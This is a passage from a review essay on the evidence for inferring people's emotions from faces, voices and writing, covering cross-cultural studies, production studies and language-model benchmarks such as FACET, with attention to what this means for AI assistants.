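These results are compatible with the weaker claims of universality. In 1994 Ekman proposed agreement above chance as the standard, and the Hadza met it on average even when they could not rely on valence and activation. Gendron and colleagues counted eleven experiments in small-scale societies since 2008. Four supported universal recognition, and three of those four used fixed options. Several of the others come from the group around Barrett, whose theory predicts variation, just as Ekman's theory predicted agreement among the Fore.

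Free labelling also has a weakness, because it tests vocabulary as well as perception. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language. Someone who has no common word for disgust can't give it as an answer, even if she perceives it. People in some societies also avoid guessing what others think or feel. But these problems don't explain why the Hadza did worse than Americans at choosing between two faces. They also don't explain the sorting results, since sorting requires no words.

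Another reply is that the photographs in the Hadza experiments showed another culture's style of expression. The people in them were African Americans posing the standard expressions, and a still photograph leaves out movement. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady (2002) pooled 97 studies of emotion recognition within and across cultures. People did better than chance with other groups, but they were about nine percentage points more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Elfenbein later compared such differences to dialects of a common language. *From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment that fits this comparison, in which observers guessed people's nationality more accurately from emotional faces than from neutral ones.

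The own-group advantage fits both theories, because people could be better at reading faces from their own group whether they learn a local version of an innate signal or learn the whole signal. Under either theory, someone reading faces across cultures can judge valence well but specific emotions less well.

### Do angry people scowl?

All of these experiments test perception, which is whether observers agree on what a face or a voice means. An assistant with a camera needs evidence about production, which is what people's faces do when they feel something. Everyone could agree that a scowl means anger even if angry people seldom scowled, just as everyone recognises a drawing of a heart although real hearts look different.

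How people produce facial expressions is harder to study than how they recognize them, because researchers have to make people feel something and then record their faces. Lee and colleagues describe a classic attempt by Carney Landis, who used music, smells and electric shocks to provoke emotions. His participants' spontaneous expressions varied greatly from person to person. When he asked them to pose expressions without feeling the emotion, their faces looked more like the typical ones. Experiments with posed photographs may therefore use expressions that are clearer than most people's spontaneous ones. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) notes that researchers also know less about cultural differences in production than in recognition.

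The main review of both kinds of evidence is Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. Its five authors come from different theoretical traditions, so it carries more weight than a statement by one camp. They asked whether facial movements are good enough evidence to diagnose six emotions, and they looked for three properties:

- **Reliability.** People who are angry should scowl most of the time. This is the same as sensitivity.
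- **Specificity.** People should scowl when they are angry and rarely otherwise.
- **Generalizability.** Both of these should hold across situations and cultures.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and frown in sadness more often than chance would predict, but that no expression was dependable enough to diagnose any of the six emotions. Angry people scowled only about 30% of the time. Even if it measured every face perfectly, a system that treats scowls as anger would therefore miss about 70% of angry people, and it would wrongly flag people who scowl because they are confused or concentrating.

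### What professional actors do

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined whether actors, whose job is to make emotions understandable, produce the textbook faces. It analysed 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of 839 people rated the emotions in the written scenarios without seeing the faces. Experts coded the actors' facial movements by hand, because the team found that software systematically miscoded some of them.

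The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and half of their scowls came in scenarios about other emotions. The link between the emotion and the expected face was stronger for fear, happiness and surprise than for anger, but still only moderate. In the most intense scenarios, the expected faces were no more common and were less specific to their emotions, perhaps because intense scenes tend to involve several emotions at once.

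Le Mau and colleagues call the share of scowls that went with anger "specificity", but it is the positive predictive value. Their figures allow a rough estimate of specificity in the usual sense. Raters assigned 128 of the 604 scenarios to anger, and the actors scowled in 30% of those, or about 38. If there were also about 38 scowls in the other 476 photographs, the actors scowled in about 8% of them, and specificity was about 92%. A scowl then raised the probability of anger from 21% to about 50%, which is useful evidence. But where only one person in fifty is angry, the same rates would mean that about 7% of scowling people are angry.

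Other participants rated the faces, alone or with the scenarios. Ratings of the two together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). A few sentences about the situation influenced observers more than the actor's face did. But Schatz wrote those sentences to evoke emotion, so the result doesn't show that ordinary messages are easier to read than faces.

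Actors' photographs are also imperfect evidence about real feeling, because the actors may not have felt what they portrayed and a photograph captures only one moment. But studies of people who did report an emotion support the same conclusion. Le Mau and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, and its correlation with measures of the emotion was 0.31.

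Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols concluded from a meta-analysis in 2021 that the six emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions. Two years later, Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy replied with a paper titled "Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals". Whether they do depends largely on what "reliably" means. A correlation of about 0.3 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, which is what a theorist like Tracy wants to establish, but it is poor support for a judgment about what one person feels.

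Feelings can also change without a visible change in the face. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* describes an experiment in which people said they were sadder after watching sad film clips, but their faces did not show more sadness.

### Millions of videos

The strongest evidence for shared expressions comes from studies of very large video collections. Cowen, Keltner and researchers at Google published the largest of these in *Nature* in 2021. They used neural networks to identify 16 facial expressions and the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event, in about six million online videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world.

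So much regularity would be hard to explain if faces meant something entirely different in each culture. But nobody in the videos reported what they felt, so the study can't show how often they felt, say, triumphant. The network learned its labels for faces from English-speaking raters in India, so the study shows that faces these raters would call triumphant occur at similar events around the world. The comparison of 12 regions also provides little evidence about small societies such as the Hadza, who upload few videos.

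*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* fills part of this gap, because its participants did report their feelings. They watched short videos at home while a webcam filmed them, and chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. Human raters and a neural network annotated the faces. The researchers then trained models to predict, from these annotations, the average feeling each video evoked. The researchers include employees of Google Research and of Hume AI, Cowen's company.

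The models predicted feelings better when they could use more faces. Predictions from one viewer's reaction to a video correlated with the average viewer's feelings about it at 0.26 for Americans and 0.14 for Japanese viewers. Averaging the reactions of enough viewers raised these correlations to 0.70 and 0.80. A film studio could use such a model to learn whether audiences find a scene funny, but an assistant that talks with one user has only one face to use. Even with averaged reactions, the model could not separate some emotions, such as sadness and anger, which fell on the same dimension of expression.

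The researchers also used people's facial expressions to predict their reports of their feelings. About 70% of what the expressions explained was particular to the individual rather than shared with other viewers, so faces did carry information about personal reactions. But the researchers could not say how accurately a face reveals one person's feelings, because they didn't know how consistently people would rate the same feeling twice.

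A model trained on American faces could not predict Japanese viewers' feelings, with a correlation of only 0.01. The correlation rose to 0.67 after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country usually move their faces. Expressions of joy, amusement, disgust and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. This supports the view that cultures share expressions but differ in how strongly they show them. A developer would therefore need data from each culture before using such a system there. The comparison included only 61 Japanese participants, and everyone saw the on-screen instruction "Use your face expressively," which may have led people to make the faces they thought they should make.

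In *Culture shapes how we feel, not how we express*, a more recent preprint, 7,633 people in 16 countries watched silent videos. When people reported the same experience, their average expressions were highly consistent across countries, ages and sexes. Both studies found that expressions have a shared structure. But the preprint found clear differences between distant regions in what people felt, whereas the earlier study found that Japanese and English-language viewers mostly felt the same and differed in how strongly they showed it. The preprint's result also describes averages rather than individuals.

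### Feeling without showing

*How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a September 2026 theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* on how people and other animals produce emotional expressions. It presents evidence that expressions are not purely learned. People blind from birth spontaneously make facial expressions similar to those of sighted people. Deaf people's emotional sounds differ acoustically from those of hearing people, but hearing listeners still recognise many of them.

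An expression can have such a biological basis and still be only loosely tied to what a person feels. Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 neuroscience articles and concluded that emotional experience and expression are at least partly separable, and that control by the front of the brain affects what the face shows. When people suppress an expression, for example, they show less but feel nearly the same, and their bodies become more aroused. Spontaneous and deliberate smiles also involve different areas of the cortex. The clearest case is Möbius syndrome, in which underdeveloped nerves paralyse the face from birth. People with the syndrome feel emotions that their faces cannot show.

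Tone of voice doesn't always match what a person feels or understands either. Nikolic and colleagues describe patients with damage to part of the right frontal lobe who no longer spontaneously put emotion into their tone of voice but still understand it in others. In a seven-day study of everyday life, people reported making all kinds of emotional sounds more often in company, though they also made many of them alone. How much emotion a listener hears therefore depends partly on whether other people are present. Temperament also affects vocal expression in at least one other species: sheep from lines bred for sociability made exaggerated calls when researchers isolated them.

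In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) looked for the facial expressions that go with 22 positive emotions. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to recount events from their own lives, alone in front of a camera, and then pick the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly. Smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight emotions, including elation and pleasant surprise. Nine others had facial signs that did not significantly involve smiling, such as a turn of the head for interest. Five, including admiration, had no specific facial movement. The study used FaceReader, the same program as in *Empathic Prompting*. Such software can miss small movements or mistake shadows for them, and a certified coder checked 7.5% of the clips by hand. Because participants chose their own most expressive moments, the signs would probably be harder to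 detect in continuous video.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, goes further and sets conscious experience aside. In his view, an octopus that inflates itself at a threat is in an emotional state whether or not it feels anything. Nikolic and colleagues note that this approach lets researchers attribute emotions to infants and animals that can't report them. For adults, it would mean that a face or voice could indicate an emotional state the person doesn't consciously feel. A system that detected such a state could be right about the emotion in Adolphs's sense but wrong about what the user would say they feel.

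## Can a person's feelings be read from their words?

Written messages need to be studied separately from facial expressions, because a writer can name her feelings and can also leave out whatever she wants to keep private. Most of the existing evidence about text doesn't address whether a writer's feelings can be read from her words.

Researchers usually test a system on texts that other readers have labeled with emotions. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 earlier datasets, including one of about 58,000 Reddit comments. In 13 of them, crowd workers, trained annotators or experts labeled the texts. If those readers misunderstood what a writer felt, a system that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

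Readers seem to share some misunderstandings. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), three readers labelled each of 1,440 social media posts that the writers had also labelled. Readers matched each other with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.57, but matched the writer with an F1 of only 0.47. Their guesses about what event had led to a post also resembled each other more than they resembled the writer's account.

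### What writers meant to express

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to upload screenshots of their own recent posts, 729 in all, and to label them. Participants could choose several of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models labelled the same screenshots. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the writer's labels.

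| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Readers like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models did better than people because they had higher recall, partly from giving more labels. They found joy in 33% of posts and "realization" in 28%, while the posts' writers reported them in 18% and 10%. The models' precision was no better than that of readers who resembled the writer, and on average across the categories, more than 60% of the models' labels were ones the writer hadn't chosen. An assistant that labeled emotions this way would often respond to feelings the user never meant to convey.

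Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the gap. When Li and colleagues merged the categories into seven broad groups, the models' F1 score rose to just 0.54. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

Posts that everyone read correctly tended to contain explicit language, such as "happy" or "thank you". Posts that people and models misread often lacked such cues or depended on context that only the author had. One author described feeling emotionally numb and having few people to talk to besides a therapist. The author labeled the post as embarrassment and sadness, but the outside label was approval.

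Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their posts expressed, not which they had felt. The scores therefore measure how well others understood what the authors meant to convey, and the authors' feelings may have been even harder to detect. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Current models are much more capable and may well make fewer mistakes with the same post, but no model can recover a fact that the author left out and the post doesn't imply.

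Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland, who labelled both the emotion they had felt during the event behind each post and the emotion they had expressed in it. The main felt and expressed emotions differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. On these posts, F1 was 0.25 lower for readers and 0.21 lower for models. Participants often left out negative feelings but rarely added feelings they hadn't had.

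Ten per cent may be too low for everyday writing. The researchers asked people to recall an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as anger, and that they had posted about. This probably favours posts in which the emotion is visible. Participants also labelled their feelings from memory, with the post in front of them.

Posts leave out much of the information about their writers' emotions. Bagdon and colleagues trained one model on the posts and another on the writers' separate descriptions of what had happened, after removing the name of the emotion they had asked about. The model trained on descriptions reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the one trained on posts. Readers also did much better when they guessed the event more accurately. Their F1 was 0.61 for the quarter of cases in which their account of the event was closest to the writer's, and 0.34 for the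 quarter in which it was furthest.

### Convincing readings that are wrong

Readers find some parts of an experience harder to infer than others. *Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) compared writers' and readers' ratings of the emotions and appraisals in 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. Each writer rated their own, and two other people then rated each review. The readers' ratings matched the writers' fairly well on whether the experience was pleasant or fair, and worst on whether circumstances were to blame. Overall, agreement was moderate at best.

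Models that learn from readers' labels also learn the readers' mistakes. Yeo and Jaidka compared models that predicted whether writers intended to recommend what they had bought. A model that learned from the writers' own emotions and appraisals was right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for one that learned from the readers' ratings.

Shu and colleagues tested 14 language models on emotion words that writers had chosen themselves rather than picked from a list. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel scared", hid the emotion words, and asked the models to fill them in. The posts contained 251 different emotion words. GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with the answers. RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model trained by filling in blanks, reached 32% without examples. Most models did worse when asked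 to reason step by step.

An exact match is a strict standard, since "grateful" counts as wrong if the writer put "thankful". Shu and colleagues also compared the words by their associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. Even then, GPT-4o got at most 44% fully right. The models overused "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", and they often chose a milder word than the writer, such as "angry" for "furious". Human observers can also understate feelings. In *CAREBench* (2026), observers re-rated 500 people's accounts of their own experiences. They gave fewer emotion labels than the people themselves had, and rated negative emotions as slightly less intense.

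In a further test, three emotion experts looked at 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different associations. Without knowing which was which, they judged which word fitted better. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. For the other 27, either a majority thought both words fitted or there was no majority. All three experts agreed on only about 36% of posts.

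This result suggests that many of GPT-4o's errors are reasonable guesses. But the experts judged how well a word suited the post, and they couldn't check how the writer had felt. They found the model's wrong answer at least as convincing as the right one. A developer who tests an assistant by asking reviewers whether its readings sound plausible will therefore miss many of its mistakes.

### Valence and activation

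In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how much a system's score depends on whose ratings it has to match. They trained models on podcast clips that observers had rated for valence and activation, then tested the models on MuSE, a collection of 273 spoken monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own feelings right after each monologue, and observers had rated segments of about 12 seconds.

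The table gives concordance correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for no agreement. The ModernBERT model processes transcripts, and the WavLM model processes the audio recordings.

| Whose ratings | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, valence | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| WavLM, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Observers, valence | – | 0.35 |
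| Observers, activation | – | −0.18 |

ModernBERT's agreement with the speakers was less than half as high as the 0.64, which on its own would suggest that the model was fairly good at judging how pleasant or unpleasant people felt. The two numbers aren't perfectly comparable, because the 0.64 is for short segments and the agreement with the speakers is for whole monologues. However, the length of the text doesn't explain the gap, because agreement with the speakers was 0.28 when the researchers had ModernBERT rate the segments separately and averaged the results.

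A better explanation is that the observers themselves scored only 0.35 on agreement with the speakers about valence, so a model that copied their ratings exactly would also score 0.35. gpt-oss-20B, a language model without this training, scored 0.34.

No model could predict how calm or stirred up the speakers felt. The sound of a voice helped WavLM predict observers' answers about this, but it barely helped predict the speakers' own answers. Developers therefore can't assume that adding voice input will let a model infer how a user feels.

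Observers and speakers agreed much more in a second collection, IEMOCAP, which consists of acted conversations (0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation). El-Tawil and colleagues think this is because the IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings. A speaker who does that has the same evidence as an observer, and may judge how she came across instead of remembering how she felt. But the collections also differ in that the IEMOCAP speakers were acting and rated stretches of about four seconds instead of two minutes.

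El-Tawil and colleagues also found that models did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. On the MuSE monologues with the highest score for personal significance, gpt-oss-20B's agreement with the speakers about valence was 0.80. Its agreement fell to 0.49 at the second-highest level, and the models' agreement was close to zero at the two lowest levels. If this holds up, an assistant could read valence well in the conversations that matter most to the user.

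But the speakers never said what was significant to them. The same model, gpt-oss-20B, scored significance from 1 to 5, using cues such as whether the events were real and personal, and the researchers checked a tenth of its scores for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to monologues whose meaning was clear, and those would also be the easiest to rate.

Significant monologues may also express more extreme feelings. One-point errors ruin the agreement if everyone in a group feels about average, but hardly matter if half the group is delighted and half is miserable. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The correlation would also be about zero if very good and very bad events were both significant.

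### Following one person over time

An assistant that talks to the same person every day could try to detect when she feels worse than usual. Psychologists have tried this by counting emotion words. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings several times a day and shared their Facebook posts. The number of emotion words in the posts neither predicted how the young adults felt nor was predicted by it. Readers' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how the young adults felt, so the posts contained information that counting missed.

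*The Language of Well-Being* (2020) found the same for speech. For a week, 185 students carried a device that recorded short clips of their conversations, and they reported their emotions four times a day. Counts of positive and negative words didn't track changes in their feelings. One reason is that a program counts "great" as positive even in "a great amount". The students were happier when they talked more, and the amount they talked was a better guide to their feelings than their emotion words. Observers who listened to the recordings could hear tone of voice as well as words, but they agreed with the students only moderately about positive emotion (a standardized coefficient of 0.37) and weakly about negative emotion (0.16).

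Language models take context into account, so they should do better than word counts. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this in real conversations with an assistant. For two weeks, 19 people told a companion app called PAIR about events in their day. They spoke or typed, and the app turned speech into text before interpreting it. PAIR used Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the user's valence, activation and dominance (how much in control a person feels). Users rated the same three things on nine-point scales, without ever seeing the app's estimates. The study covered 1,093 sessions.

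The table shows how strongly the estimates correlated with users' ratings at the start of a session.

| Method | Valence | Dominance | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same model without step-by-step appraisal instructions | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| Emotion-word list | 0.32 | not reported | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.67 means that the estimates account for about 45% of the variation in users' valence ratings, while 0.24 for activation means about 6%. A current language model can get a useful impression of how good or bad a person feels from a description of her day, and a far better one than a word list can. These correlations are not comparable with the coefficients of El-Tawil and colleagues, which also fall when the scale is shifted. The correlations also combine all users, so some of the agreement may come from lasting differences between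 cheerful and gloomy people. And the users were describing events to an app that offers emotional support, which gives a model much more information than a terse message about a report.

In interviews, eight of the 19 users said that PAIR identified the kind of feeling but got its strength wrong. One said she was only venting and wasn't really mad. Another began to soften her wording so that the app wouldn't exaggerate her feelings, and a third made hers more explicit because the app's first interpretation seemed flat. Users may therefore change how they write in response to a system's errors, so what they write to it may not be the same kind of evidence as a post written for friends. PAIR also predicted that users would be calmer after a conversation than they were, by about one point on the nine-point scale.

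Users still felt understood. They gave PAIR an average of 5.45 out of 7 for understanding, but these ratings were almost unrelated to the accuracy of its estimates (correlations with the size of the error ranged from −0.01 to 0.10). Users said they felt understood when the app asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. A company can't use such ratings as evidence that its assistant reads emotions correctly. Two weeks of learning about the users also didn't clearly improve PAIR's estimates of valence.

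### How reliable are people's own reports?

All of these comparisons treat the person's own account as the right answer. But self-reports have weaknesses beyond those Keltner and Cordaro point out. People may give the answer that makes them look better or click through a survey without thinking. Li and colleagues checked the labels that people gave their own posts and found that 9.2% had no reasonable basis in the post. They kept these labels because an outsider can't tell a careless answer from a feeling that the post doesn't show.

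Random error in self-reports makes every system look worse than it is. If only the self-reports contain such error, then

*observed correlation* = *true correlation* × √*reliability*

where reliability is the share of the variation in the reports that isn't random. With a reliability of 0.7, even a system that knew exactly how everyone felt would reach a correlation of only 0.84, and PAIR's 0.67 for valence would correspond to a true correlation of 0.80.

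The same correction would raise PAIR's correlation for activation only from 0.24 to 0.28. Random error could explain the whole difference between the correlations for valence and activation only if people's reports of activation were about an eighth as reliable as their reports of valence. It seems more likely that how stirred up people are is harder to judge from their words than how good or bad they feel, or that "activation" means something different to the person who feels it and the person who judges it.

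Errors can also be systematic, as when someone never admits to anger, and no formula corrects for that. A third source of evidence, such as observers' ratings, can help. *The Language of Well-Being* used such ratings to find out why word counts and self-reports disagreed. The ratings agreed somewhat with the self-reports but hardly at all with the word counts, so the word counts were probably inaccurate. This supports using self-reports, but it doesn't settle who is right when a person and an observer disagree, and they disagreed a lot about negative emotion.

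If the question is how a user feels, her own report remains the best single standard. Replacing it with observers' labels would only bring back the original problem. Better standards would combine several measures:

- Users would rate what they felt and what they meant to express separately, soon after sending a message and before seeing the assistant's interpretation.
- They would also say how sure they are, and could answer that they don't know.
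- Researchers would repeat some questions in different words to measure reliability, and would collect observers' ratings of the same messages.
- The messages would include ordinary requests, since most users of an assistant aren't describing their feelings.

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), participants answered 81 questions a day on topics such as worry and aggression, and the researchers averaged the answers into five scores. Averaging reduces random error, but nobody will answer 81 questions after each message to an assistant. Shorter questionnaires also need to be validated. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* (2026) examines eleven questions that researchers had already used in several studies of people without a psychiatric diagnosis, although nobody had validated them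 for that purpose.

*Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) describes a system that lets people report their emotions on a quick scale, in a journal or in a conversation with a chatbot, and then asks how confident they are. The chatbot is meant to help when a feeling is mixed or hard to put into words, but it could also influence what people report. One of PAIR's users said the app could identify her emotion even when she had no words for it. Her agreement might mean the app was right, or that she had accepted a plausible suggestion. To find out which, researchers would have to ask her how she feels before the chatbot does.

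## How well do language models judge emotion, and for whom?

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) reported that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, while people had averaged 56%. The models dated from around the start of 2025 and included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, models of that generation often misjudged what real writers felt or meant to express. The tests differ in that the people in the questions are invented, so the right answers come from experts or a psychological theory rather than from asking someone how they feel.

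In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the obvious choice. The item is about what people in his position usually feel, though a real Alfonso might feel regret because he had hoped to see the supervisor disciplined.

| Test | What test-takers choose | Basis of the right answer | Models' score |
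|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion someone most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions that best fit a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in difficulty | Experts' judgment | 78% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Two thoughts they would have in a stressful moment at work | Theory of healthy and unhealthy coping | 86% |
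| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to treat an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 75% |

The items of the first three tests are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models did just as well on the regulation items, which are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which people found about as difficult as the originals. Raters judged 88% of its scenarios not very similar to any existing one. The models clearly contain a lot of information about which feelings usually go with which situations.

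The emotion a theory predicts isn't always the one most people would choose. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) generated 1,280 questions from templates and put them to 567 people. In one story, Amy wants to go to the local state college, but it rejects her. According to the theory behind the questions, she will be frustrated if she thought she could influence the decision, and disappointed if she thought it was mostly random. In another set of stories, which varied how safe and how expected the outcome was, individual participants chose the majority's emotion 69% of the time, but the theory's answer agreed with the participants' only 41% of the time.

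Gandhi and colleagues therefore scored GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro against the majority's answers. On the emotion questions in stories like Amy's, Claude matched the majority 62% of the time, and individual participants did 64% of the time. A perfect score would still have limited value for an assistant. If real applicants in Amy's position differed as much as these participants did, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% but misjudge about one applicant in three.

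### Hidden feelings

Models do much worse when people don't say what they mean. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on FACET, a set of 480 items in English and Chinese that psychologists wrote with help from GPT. In the items on "apparent" emotion, a narrator describes a feeling more or less openly. In one, the narrator is new to a big city and says that colleagues stop talking when the narrator appears, and the right answer is loneliness. In the items on "hidden" emotion, the last line of a conversation doesn't literally express what the speaker feels. The model has to choose from 62 emotions and match the experts' choice exactly.

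| Model | Apparent emotion, English | Hidden emotion, English | Hidden emotion, Chinese | Crisis severity, English | Rank in dialogue, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 23% | 38% | 52% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 26% | 51% | 49% | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 48% | 25% | 36% | 46% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 31% | 50% | 48% | 4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 47% | 31% | 50% | 57% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% | 48% | 58% | 6 |
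| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% | 57% | 72% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% | 58% | 64% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% | 9 |

In English, every model scored at least 16 points lower on hidden emotion than on apparent emotion. Items with more than one correct emotion don't explain the gap, because they make up about a third of each kind.

All nine models did better on hidden emotion in Chinese than in English, GPT-5 by 26 points. A lack of English training data is an unlikely reason, because the models from American companies showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, and some of the English labels may fit the conversations less well. GPT-5's 32% in English may therefore understate how well it could detect an English speaker's hidden feelings. Requiring an exact match also lowers the scores. Newer models may do better, so the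 gap between the two kinds of item is more informative than the scores themselves.

### A polite question, misread

Most of the models made the same mistake on one of the hidden items. In it, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature", makes no specific suggestions, and talks only about seniority. The junior colleague answers, "So do you have any specific suggestions?"

The question is worded as a polite request for feedback, but it draws attention to the senior employee having just failed to offer any. The experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Most models chose "grievance". Lv and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere in the test, with models mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt.

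The models got the valence right, because both answers describe unpleasant feelings, but they were wrong about what the junior colleague was doing. Suppose she pastes the exchange into an assistant and asks what to write next. An assistant that infers she is hurt might reassure her that the proposal has merit and suggest waiting before she replies. If it identifies that she is pushing back, it can help her ask for concrete objections. She may also really want suggestions, which a real user could tell the assistant. Because she is a character in a test item, the experts' answer is also a guess.

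*Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) describes earlier work by Tak, Jonathan Gratch and Klaus Scherer that found a similar weakness. They used 5,636 people's accounts of their own emotional experiences in English, French and German. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 predicted the emotions well overall but had trouble with shame, fear and irritation, and their predictions of control and power appraisals were close to random. In a second study, both models appraised situations much like an agreeable, emotionally competent person who feels powerless and dissatisfied with life. An assistant with this bias would tend to comfort people who are ready to act. Telling the models about the person's personality reduced the bias somewhat, but not consistently.

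### From recognition to conversation

In the rest of FACET, models reply to people who are upset. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies in pairs, and Lv and colleagues turned its choices into chess-style ratings. Gemini was also one of the nine models being rated. The researchers chose it as the judge after checking several candidates against professional counsellors, and they hid which model had written each reply. Gemini ranked its own replies seventh in English, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much.

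The models that were best at recognising emotions were not the best at replying. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but its dialogue ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. Against Kimi K2 in English, it won only 1.4% of the comparisons that didn't end in a draw. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and dialogue rating was about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, this is not clear evidence of a relationship in either direction.

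"Quality" here includes more than helping users manage their emotions. In English, GPT-5 was rated second best at that, and it lost mainly because its tone was less natural and matched the user's mood less well. One user had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a structured list of ways to raise the matter with him. Doubao asked whether it had felt as if something was stuck in her chest, and pointed out that her husband could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers.

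Lv and colleagues regard Doubao's reply as the more empathetic, and many readers would probably agree, but it also relies on a bigger guess about the user's feelings. She is fictional, so she can't say whether she felt anything in her chest or whether the birthday bothered her. A test like this favors replies that sound perceptive, even if they are wrong. Users of the companion app PAIR felt about equally understood whether or not its estimates were accurate.

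### Grading a crisis

FACET also contains 60 case histories for which models rate the risk of suicide on a five-level scale, from passive thoughts of suicide (level 1) to an imminent attempt (level 5). In one case, 15-year-old John sobs late at night and has written a note asking whether anyone would care if he disappeared, and a small knife is present. He also keeps up his schoolwork and has invited classmates to a basketball game. The experts put him at level 2, active thoughts of suicide without a concrete plan.

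Random guessing would get 20% right. The models scored between 42% and 72% in English, and between 34% (GLM-4.5) and 77% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in Chinese. They had the most trouble with levels 2 to 4. When the signs conflicted, most models tended to rate the risk too high. For example, several models gave an elevated rating to a user who was frustrated about stress at work but looking forward to a vacation, because of isolated negative phrases. Lv and colleagues suspect that models err in this direction because safety training penalises missed cases more than false alarms, but they didn't test this.

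These results show how well models grade risk. A developer can't use them to estimate how often an assistant would raise a false alarm in ordinary conversation, because even the lowest level on the scale involves thoughts of suicide. To estimate that, researchers would need to measure specificity on many messages from people who are not at risk.

### Typical feelings and particular people

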